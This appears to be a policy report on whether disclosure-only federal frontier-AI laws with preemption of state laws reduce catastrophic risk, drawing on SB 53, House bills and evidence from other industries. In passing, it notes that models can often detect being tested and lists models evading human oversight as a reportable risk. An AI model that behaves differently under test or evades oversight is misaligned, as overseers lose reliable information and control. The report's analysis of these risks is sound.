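# Do disclosure-only federal rules for frontier AI reduce catastrophic risk?

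## What would a disclosure-only federal law require, and what would states give up?

Frontier AI models are the AI systems that take the most computing power to train. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. American lawmakers disagree about how to limit their catastrophic risk, the risk that a single AI-related event causes mass death or injury, or billions of dollars in damage. One approach is to make the companies disclose what they know about this risk and what they are doing about it.

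A disclosure-only rule requires three things of a frontier developer (a company that trains frontier AI models). The developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must publish a model report, often called a system card, on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. It must also send the government an incident notice when a serious safety event occurs. The rule does not require any outside check on what the company writes or any particular level of safety. Proposals in Washington usually pair disclosure with preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress would require disclosure, and states would lose the power to regulate the same matters. Whether that trade reduces catastrophic risk depends on what the disclosures achieve and what states would otherwise have done.

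As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a disclosure-only law for frontier AI, and the leading House bill goes beyond disclosure. This report therefore has to construct an example from the duties in California's existing disclosure law and the preemption clause in the bills before the House.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) suggested that a future Congress could use SB 53 as a blueprint, and the House proposals of 2026 borrow much of its wording.

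The law covers any developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins counted only a few models above the compute threshold, though they expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. They also warned that more efficient training could produce dangerous models below the threshold. Starting in 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the thresholds.

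A large developer's first duty is to write a framework, publish it, follow it and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the security of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy) and the risks of internal deployment (a developer's use of a model inside the company). The company decides what to say on each topic. For example, the developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess risk, but one that seldom used them could apparently comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits of some systems, but legislators removed that requirement before passage.

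The second duty is to publish a model report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must report basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they describe and justify the redaction.

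Developers must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The frameworks and model reports are public, but the incident notices and internal-use summaries are not, because they are exempt from California's public records law. The Office can choose to share them with other officials, and starting in 2027 it will send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymized annual report on incidents.

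SB 53 backs these duties with whistleblower protection. A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute.

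All of this hangs on the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
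- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes harm from information that is already public elsewhere, and it does not count a fall in share prices as property damage. It puts an event that kills 51 people in the same class as one that kills millions. It also excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents.

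In SB 53, California's Legislature found that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" and did not claim that disclosure would be enough. It also found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them did so consistently. A federal copy of SB 53 would add little to what the public can already learn, because anyone can read the frameworks that developers publish online. It would mainly add a federal recipient for the confidential reports and a duty that did not depend on one state's law.

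### Preemption, floors and ceilings

In SB 53, California made the disclosure-for-preemption trade at the local level. The law overrides any city or county rule adopted in 2025 or later that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore cannot require an audit of a developer's safety framework, even though the state does not require one either. The preemption clause is much broader than the duties the law created.

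A federal law can set a floor or a ceiling for state laws. A floor is a minimum that lets stricter state laws stand. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so an employer in a state with a higher minimum must pay the higher rate. A ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed. The clearest example in AI policy is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), now before the U.S. House of Representatives. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk.

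Supporters of a ceiling want to spare companies fifty sets of rules. The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That count covers all kinds of AI laws, and far fewer address catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act lists three state statutes, from California, New York and Illinois, which share most of their structure. SB 53 also provides a way to avoid duplicate incident reporting without preemption. California's Office of Emergency Services may let developers comply with federal reporting rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least as strict.

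### Where Congress stands

The first attempt at preemption was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it. That November, House Republicans considered adding a similar ban to the annual defense bill, as Common Dreams reported in *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

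President Trump then acted without Congress. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). On 20 March 2026, the White House released a legislative framework that sought a "minimally burdensome national standard".

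On 4 June Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that combined federal safety duties with preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it would make the federal standard a ceiling instead of a floor, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors split up the draft and on 23 July introduced its frontier-safety part as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

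On 19 November Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a revision that would turn the bill's preemption clause into a floor that states could exceed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

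### How much state authority each proposal would take

The three-year limit on preemption that several accounts describe belongs to the June draft, not the FRONTIER Act. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum describes a clause in that draft that would bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development, and that would expire after three years. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, which deals with state law, has no expiry date, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan mentions none. So between June and July, the sponsors narrowed the subject matter of the preemption and dropped its time limit.

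| Proposal | Duties on developers | Effect on state law | Limit on preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (4 June) | Disclosure and audits | Bars laws that specifically regulate model development | Three years |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (25 June) | Confidential reports to government | No preemption clause; restricts states' use of the reports | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act (23 July) | Disclosure, audits, emergency orders | Ceiling on transparency, auditing and incident reporting | None |
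| Trahan outline (19 November) | Revised FRONTIER Act, full text unreleased | Floor: more protective state laws survive | Unknown |

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic-risk information, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The auditing area includes any requirement that a developer obtain certification or other approval before training or releasing a model, so states could not require a licence for either. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for those who use or deploy AI, their protections for minors, and their control over what state agencies buy.

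Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, but it is unclear whether a duty already in force counts as a "new" obligation. More important for catastrophic risk, none of the three areas plainly covers a binding safety duty, such as a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A court would have to decide whether states could still pass one. A state could argue that Section 9 leaves it free to do so. A developer could reply that the exception for deployment rules applies only where a state places no substantive obligations on developers over training or release, and that Congress meant to reserve the power to impose those obligations for itself.

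Trahan's outline raises a different difficulty because, under a floor, someone must judge which of two laws is more protective. That is easy when one allows 15 days for an incident notice and the other allows 72 hours, and harder when a state law covers fewer companies but requires more of them.

The FRONTIER Act goes beyond disclosure by requiring independent audits and letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. Unlike SB 53, however, it has no whistleblower protections. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the sponsors left out the ones in the June draft.

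Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has a bill closer to pure disclosure. His *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), also before the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Secretary of Commerce designate the models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Their developers would have seven days to report certain events and discoveries to the Secretary, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight, the theft of model weights, and capabilities that could materially help someone build a biological weapon. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck or a third party prevented the harm. The bill doesn't require a published framework, a model report or an audit. Incident reporting is the only one of the three disclosure duties it includes, and the reports would be confidential.

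It has no preemption clause either, so states could keep passing their own laws. But no federal, state or local government could use the submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Agencies could still use the information to respond to a danger. A state that wanted to act against a developer over an incident would have to establish the facts independently.

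Neither House bill settles what states would give up under a disclosure-only federal law. Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act's clause matches preemption to the functions that the federal law takes over. Under that approach, a disclosure-only law would displace state rules on frameworks, model reports and incident notices, but states could still require audits or set binding safety duties. A clause like the June draft's would take those powers away for three years. If Congress instead copied the clause that California applied to its cities, states would lose them permanently, with no federal audit requirements or binding safety duties to replace theirs.

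## How could publishing information make a catastrophe less likely?

A safety report makes an AI model safer only if someone reads it and acts on it. For a disclosure to help prevent a catastrophe, a danger must exist, the disclosure must show it, and someone must notice it, be able to act, and lower the risk in time.

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compared eighteen disclosure policies and described how such policies work as an "action cycle". A company publishes information, and customers, investors, employees or neighbors change what they do in response. The company notices and changes its products or practices. In Los Angeles, for example, restaurants must post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners can avoid restaurants with a C, which gives the owners a reason to clean their kitchens.

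Disclosure can change behavior without achieving its purpose. For example, nutrition labels might lead shoppers to buy cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, which would not reduce heart disease. Fung and colleagues would say that such a policy has effects but is not effective. An AI developer might likewise respond to a reporting duty by running more tests and writing longer reports, while releasing the same models on the same dates.

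People use new information when it matters to them, fits the way they already make decisions, and is easy to understand. A letter grade on a restaurant door meets all three conditions. The safety data sheets that American employers must provide for hazardous chemicals do much worse. In one study, workers understood only about 60 percent of the sheets' contents, and even a worker who understands the danger may find it hard to change jobs.

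Even people who notice a danger and want to stop it may be unable to. In *Toward Collaborative Transparency*, a chapter of the same book, Fung, Graham and Weil describe how villagers and health workers in southern China spread word of a mysterious respiratory illness in late 2002 and early 2003. The World Health Organization heard about the illness, but its rules allowed it to respond only to alerts from governments, and the Chinese government denied the outbreak. By the time the organization issued a global alert on 12 March 2003, travelers were already carrying the disease, SARS, abroad, and it killed 774 people in all.

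Disclosure also cannot reveal dangers that the developer has not found. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls current methods for testing AI models "nascent and ad hoc". It also cites evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them. Tests could then understate the harm a model would do in use, and a developer that reported the results honestly could still mislead readers.

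### Customers and investors

The action cycle fits customers and investors best. A bank choosing an AI supplier could read the model reports and avoid a developer with weak safeguards. Investors could refuse to fund a company that seemed likely to cause a disaster. Either response would give the developer a financial reason to improve.

Economists have a well-known argument that companies in this position will disclose without any law. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that, under certain conditions, sellers who know the quality of their products will reveal it voluntarily, a result called unraveling.

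Suppose developers' safety levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own level and can prove it at no cost, and customers will pay more for a safer product. If every developer stays silent, customers assume each one is at the average, 50. A developer at 80 loses money by being taken for a 50, so it publishes its level, and so does everyone else above 50. Customers now know that the silent developers are between 0 and 50, so they assume 25. Every developer above 25 then publishes, the assumed level drops to 12.5, and so on until only a developer at 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes a version that proceeds one firm at a time. The best firm discloses, which means any silent firm must be less than the best, so the second-best firm discloses too. If this worked for AI safety, a disclosure law would be unnecessary.

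It does not work for AI safety, for two reasons. One is that outsiders cannot verify the claims. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* states the condition that antifraud laws must be strong enough to confine sellers to truthful statements. But a developer at 20 can publish much the same safety framework as a developer at 80, and an outsider would struggle to prove it false, especially when it concerns a disaster that has never happened. Customers who can't tell the two developers apart have no reason to pay the safer one more.

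The other reason is that most victims of a catastrophe, such as the release of a pathogen with a model's help, would not be the developer's customers. A customer who switches from a developer at 40 to one at 80 may pay more or get a less useful product, while nearly all of the added safety benefits other people. So even if every developer could prove its safety level, customers would pay little for a high one, and developers would have little reason to reveal theirs. Investors have somewhat more at stake, because a disaster could wipe out their shares. But they can't lose more than they invested, and a catastrophe could cost far more than the company is worth.

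In practice, developers have not disclosed everything. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of how much major developers disclosed, in which the average score was 31 percent for how they reduced risks and 15 percent for the effects of their models once in use.

A federal mandate could make silent developers publish, but it would not make their claims verifiable or give customers a stake in the safety of strangers. Fung, Graham and Weil recognize the second problem in their book's last chapter, *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, where they argue that disclosure suits only problems for which uneven results are acceptable. Congress banned leaded gasoline instead of requiring labels and letting drivers choose, because labels would have left children in some towns breathing more lead than children in others. Uneven results are even less acceptable for catastrophic AI risk, because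 if disclosure makes four developers careful and a fifth ignores it, the fifth can still cause a disaster that affects everyone.

### Courts, employees, governments and rivals

Courts can act on behalf of people who were never customers. A published framework gives a plaintiff evidence of what the developer knew and what it said it would do, though how far a court would hold the developer to those words is a separate legal question. Bommasani and colleagues expect companies with suspect safety practices to be the most exposed to lawsuits, so the threat of a suit could make a developer more careful before anything goes wrong. But they also describe litigation as reactive and piecemeal. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, infected 5 to 10 percent of all computers on the internet within a day. A court convicted him, but the security flaws remained. Deterrence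 is also weaker than usual for a catastrophe, because no court can make a company pay more than it has.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out, and they are one of the few sources of information that don't depend on the company's honesty. Once a developer has published a framework, an employee can compare it with what happens at work, and a specific broken promise is easier to report than a general worry. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but a disclosure-only law could omit that protection.

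Governments can use disclosures even if the public never reads them. Bommasani and colleagues list three uses: deciding which AI systems to buy, designing better policy, and directing limited enforcement resources. Designing better policy matters most for catastrophic risk. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave society unprotected if they wait. They write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". On this view, the law is useful mainly for the evidence it provides for writing the next one.

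This is probably the best theoretical argument for starting with disclosure, but preemption weakens it more than any other, because learning reduces risk only if the government that learns something can act on it. Under a broad preemption clause, California might discover from its incident notices that a common practice was dangerous and be able only to tell Congress, with no power to forbid the practice itself.

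A company without much safety expertise can also copy the danger thresholds and tests that a more careful rival has published, even if no customer demands it. But imitation can lower standards too. If a developer reads its rivals' frameworks and finds that no other company runs an expensive test, it may stop running the test as well.

Finally, a disclosure rule could reduce risk even if nobody reads what companies publish. To publish a plan for handling stolen model weights, a company has to have one, so someone there has to think through who would do what. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, and the closest evidence comes from pollution disclosure. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) cites research showing that some chemical companies cut their toxic emissions after Congress made them disclose the amounts, but before the public or the press had reacted. Counting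 the emissions may have embarrassed some managers into reducing them.

But chemical companies also wanted to avoid stricter pollution rules, according to *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, so the disclosure law worked partly because a tougher law was possible. For AI developers, a federal ceiling would prevent states from passing stricter rules as soon as the disclosure duties began, leaving only the threat of stricter federal rules.

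### A worked example

A rough calculation shows how much these links matter. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that:

- half of all catastrophic risk comes from dangers that are visible in the disclosures;
- there is a one-half chance that someone notices a visible danger;
- there is a 0.3 chance that someone acts in time on a danger that has been noticed;
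- the act halves the risk from that danger.

The share of total risk that disclosure removes is the product of the four numbers:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0375

That is a cut of about 4 percent, which would lower a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to about 9.6 percent. None of the four assumptions is especially pessimistic. The result is small because at most half of the effect gets through each step.

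The next table shows what happens if one link becomes perfect and the others stay as they are.

| Link made perfect | Cut in total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 3.75% |
| Disclosures show every danger | 7.5% |
| Someone notices every visible danger | 7.5% |
| Someone always acts in time | 12.5% |
| The act removes the danger completely | 7.5% |

Timely action has the lowest number in this example, so it has the most room for improvement. Adding 0.1 to the chance of timely action increases the risk reduction by 1.25 percentage points, compared with 0.75 for adding 0.1 to any of the other numbers. But requiring one more table in a model report takes far less money and effort than giving an agency the staff and legal power to stop a release.

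A disclosure-only law would mainly raise the first number, and perhaps slightly raise the second. Preemption would lower the third, because it bars some of the people who could have acted from doing so. Suppose a federal law made every danger visible, doubling the first number from 0.5 to 1, but its preemption clause halved the chance of timely action from 0.3 to 0.15. The two changes would cancel, and the reduction in risk would still be 3.75 percent. A real federal law would probably improve visibility less than that, since SB 53 already requires most of the same documents.

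The calculation leaves out the benefit of writing a plan down, which doesn't depend on anyone noticing anything. It also treats the four numbers as fixed, although they differ from one danger to the next. If developers are least open about their worst problems, the average visibility of 0.5 overstates what disclosure can do. The chance of timely action also falls as AI progress speeds up, because there is less time between a warning and the harm. Finally, the calculation assumes that disclosure never makes things worse, but a regulator reassured by a report could look elsewhere.

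### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 grew out of an argument in the California Report of June 2025 that accounts for these weaknesses. The report came from a study that Governor Newsom commissioned in September 2024 on how California should govern AI, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. It takes no position on any particular bill, but it recommends an approach it calls "trust but verify". Under this approach, policy should draw on what developers know, because they know more about their models than anyone else, but someone independent should check what they say, because they profit from those models.

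Bommasani and colleagues use the history of two industries to argue that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification is necessary. Tobacco companies had their own research showing that smoking was harmful, and they paid for campaigns to cast doubt on it. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a single line on each pack saying that smoking "may be hazardous", and it preempted stronger responses by the states. Oil companies had accurate forecasts of global warming by the 1980s but told the public that the science was uncertain. In both cases, outsiders had no way to make the companies share their information honestly.

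These are analogies, and the authors do not claim that AI companies share the motives of tobacco companies. Many AI developers, unlike tobacco companies, have published warnings about their own products. But the argument doesn't depend on bad faith, because a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will sincerely report that it is.

The California Report also gives pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as examples of regulation that worked. All three are binding requirements that go beyond disclosure. A builder in California, for example, must make the stairs safe.

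The California Report recommends verifying developers' claims by protecting whistleblowers, giving outside researchers legal protection to test models, and collecting reports of harm after release. It also favors independent risk assessment. SB 53 requires no outside audits, but Ziosi and colleagues still count it as a "trust but verify" law because it empowers government bodies to check what companies claim. They add that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Their view deserves some weight because several of them helped write the California Report, although one of those, Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic. A disclosure-only federal law without whistleblower protection would provide less verification than SB 53 does.

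## What has mandatory disclosure achieved in other industries?

Economists have measured how disclosure laws affected pollution, injuries and illness in several industries, mostly using a method called difference-in-differences. If pollution falls by 15 percent where a disclosure law applies and by 5 percent in similar places without one, researchers attribute the extra 10 percentage points to the law. This is valid only if both groups of places would have had the same trend without the law, and the most famous example of a successful disclosure law may not meet this condition.

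### Fracking, mines and stolen data

Some of the best evidence comes from fracking, in which companies pump fluid into deep rock at high pressure to release oil and gas. Around 2010, American states began to require companies to disclose each new well's location, its operator and the chemicals in the fluid. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities*, used the states' different starting dates to test whether the rules made rivers and streams cleaner. They gathered 325,351 water measurements from 2,209 watersheds between 2006 and 2019 and looked for four salts that fracking wastewater contains in high concentrations. After the rules took effect, salt levels in watersheds with fracking fell by 9 to 14 percent relative to nearby watersheds without it. The fall was statistically significant for three of the four salts.

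Several checks support this result. Salt levels usually jump between three and six months after drilling starts, when a well brings up large amounts of wastewater. Under the disclosure rules, that jump was 22 percent smaller. Operators also had fewer spills. Salt levels did not fall significantly in places with only conventional drilling, which the rules did not cover. Because the measurements came from water-monitoring stations, companies could not improve the result by changing what they reported.

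The rules seem to have worked through local pressure. After they took effect, local newspapers ran more stories about fracking's environmental effects, anti-fracking groups gained volunteers, and protests became more common. Water quality improved more in counties that had a local newspaper or an environmental group. Bonetti and colleagues also suggest that disclosure may have encouraged debate about stricter rules, such as bans, giving operators another reason to improve.

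Operators drilled only slightly fewer wells, however, and produced as much from each one. Most of the gain came from handling wastewater better. If AI developers responded the same way, they would put better safeguards around much the same models. That would help prevent the theft of model weights, but would do less to reduce the risk from a model that nobody knows how to make safe.

The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, required owners of American mines to include their safety records in their financial reports if they were registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees companies that sell shares to the public. The records were already public elsewhere, so any change in behavior had to come from including them in financial reports. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues,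 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners were not registered. Citations, which government inspectors issue for safety violations, fell by about 11 percent per hour of inspection and injuries fell by 13 percent, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, a commentary on the working paper. In an earlier summary, Christensen and colleagues also reported that share prices responded to news of citations and that the safer mines may have become less productive.

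This is encouraging for a federal law that mostly repeats what SB 53 requires, because it suggests that putting an already known fact in a document investors read can change a company's behavior. But the mines had inspectors and binding safety rules throughout, and a citation is an inspector's finding that the owner broke one of those rules. The study therefore measured the effect of adding disclosure to inspection, while a disclosure-only AI law would not provide for inspections.

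Data-breach laws, which make companies tell people when someone may have stolen their personal data, had a smaller and less certain effect. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used Federal Trade Commission data to estimate that states' adoption of these laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1 percent between 2002 and 2009, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016). An earlier version, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of only 2 percent, as Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

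Company breaches caused at most 35 percent of known identity thefts. If the whole 6.1 percent reduction came from those cases, the laws prevented at least a sixth of them, a respectable result. But *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether these laws work "far from settled". One difficulty, which Kesari points out in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, is that the laws vary in what companies must tell regulators and in who can enforce them, so an average over all of them may hide the effects of the ones that work.

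Romanosky and his co-authors expected breach disclosure laws to work partly by letting people protect themselves. Someone who learns of a breach can cancel a credit card, but an ordinary person can do much less after learning that a model has helped someone make a pathogen.

### Better numbers, same harm

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, is the best-known American disclosure program for pollution. It requires factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release. The reported amounts fell a great deal, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall the law caused because nobody had collected the same figures before the program began.

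The companies also supply the figures themselves. Large drops in reported air emissions did not always match readings from the Environmental Protection Agency's monitors. The reported amounts of lead and nitric acid also departed from Benford's law, a pattern in many large sets of measurements in which about 30 percent of the figures start with a 1 and each higher first digit is less common than the one before. This suggests that plants were not reporting accurately. The inventory as a whole fits the pattern fairly well, so the problem may have been confined to certain chemicals. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that the lead figures later became more accurate, which they call a puzzle.

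Mistakes can also make a company look worse than it is. ProPublica once sent a reporter to Portland to investigate an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air, which turned out to be a false alarm. Anyone could read the alarming emissions data on the agency's website, but before ProPublica investigated, no other journalist had covered it and no regulator had acted.

Researchers could at least check the factories' reports against air monitors, whereas outsiders have no such instrument for checking an AI developer's claims.

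Even accurate figures can mislead if companies change what goes into them. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were. Death rates among bypass patients then fell, and several early studies of New York concluded that care had improved dramatically. But in one survey, 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates for surgery because of the published rates. Surgeons know more about their patients than any database records, so choosing healthier patients could improve a surgeon's rating even after the adjustment.

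In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) avoided this problem by studying elderly Medicare patients across the country who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little control over who arrives with one. Compared with patients in other states, sicker patients in New York and Pennsylvania did worse after the report cards appeared. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent, and their repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points, from a base of 5.5 percent. Healthier patients had more bypass operations but gained little from them.

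One benefit of the report cards was that more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues still conclude that the program left patients and society worse off in the short run. They had at most four years of data after publication began, and they caution that the long-run effects could be better.

AI developers similarly choose which tests to run and how hard to push a model to reveal a dangerous ability. A developer under pressure to publish good results could run easier tests, which would improve its reports without making its models safer.

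Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are the standard example of a disclosure policy that works, but they raise a different problem. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that after the county introduced the grades in January 1998, inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted grades, and officials and commentators cited the health finding in most of the debates that researchers later identified.

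Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used decades of additional data to test the 2003 finding that Los Angeles's restaurant grades reduced illness. A large salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one egg ranch, had hit southern California in the mid-1990s and was fading when the grades were introduced. In 1998, reported salmonella rates fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles but by 41 percent in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the 2003 method to southern California without Los Angeles, they found the same apparent benefit, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy. They conclude that there is little credible evidence that the grades reduced illness. They did not re-examine the finding that inspection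 scores rose.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) argue that illness in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California. They accept that the difference from the rest of southern California is not statistically significant, and suggest that the grades may have had spillover effects there. That is possible, but the spillover in Orange County would have to be larger than the effect in Los Angeles. Orange County's rate also fell by 18 percent in 1996, two years before the grades began. The end of the outbreak is a simpler explanation.

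### The Cruise robotaxi

The closest case to a disclosure law for frontier AI involves Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that used AI to run driverless taxis in San Francisco. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, had required companies like Cruise to report certain crashes. Under the rules in force in 2023, a company had to file a first report within one day and an update on the tenth day. The reports had to describe what happened before, during and after the crash.

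NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which settled the case, describes a crash on 2 October 2023 in which a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit the pedestrian, who ended up underneath it. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet.

The next day Cruise gave NHTSA a video that showed the whole event. It then omitted the dragging from both its one-day report and its ten-day report, filed on 11 October. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed the first two reports.

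California's Department of Motor Vehicles could act without waiting for NHTSA to settle the matter because it had issued the permit that let Cruise carry passengers without a driver. It took the permit away. State regulators said the cars were a danger to the public, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide (Fortune, 2024). Cruise also recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. NHTSA opened a separate investigation into possible defects (Insurance Journal, 2024).

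In September 2024, almost a year after the crash, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. It also agreed to meet NHTSA every quarter and report regularly on its operations, software updates and traffic violations. It had to report on the framework it used to judge safety, including the benchmarks it would use to decide when to scale back. A review of its earlier reports found four more that needed additional detail. So the reporting rule did improve what NHTSA knew, but much of the improvement came after Cruise had broken the rule.

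If the reporting rule had been the only law, Cruise could have kept its taxis on the road while NHTSA worked out whether the reports were complete, and it would have owed a fine a year later. Bad publicity or pressure from General Motors might have led Cruise to stop anyway, but no official could have made it stop. NHTSA could in fact also investigate defects under vehicle-safety law, a power that a disclosure-only AI law would not give to anyone.

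In this case, the reporting rule was federal and the permit power was California's. If Congress combined a disclosure-only law with the FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause, which rules out state licences for AI models, the federal government would receive the reports and no government would have an equivalent permit power.

### Consumers and experts

Two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, argue that lawmakers should largely give up on mandatory disclosure. Ben-Shahar (2014) writes in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a short summary of their book's argument, that it "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". His examples include fine print that nobody reads and the long terms that people click to accept.

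*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) reviews how often mandatory disclosure laws fail to inform people or improve their decisions. It attributes these failures to the politics of passing the laws, the incentives of the companies that must comply and, above all, people's limited ability to use what they receive. It also argues that disclosure often hurts the people it is supposed to help. A later essay, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015), advises policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then choose a response that would help.

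The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that they overreach and ignore many cases in which disclosure seems to work. The fracking and mining results support that reply. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of their book, treats the best design for disclosure as an open question.

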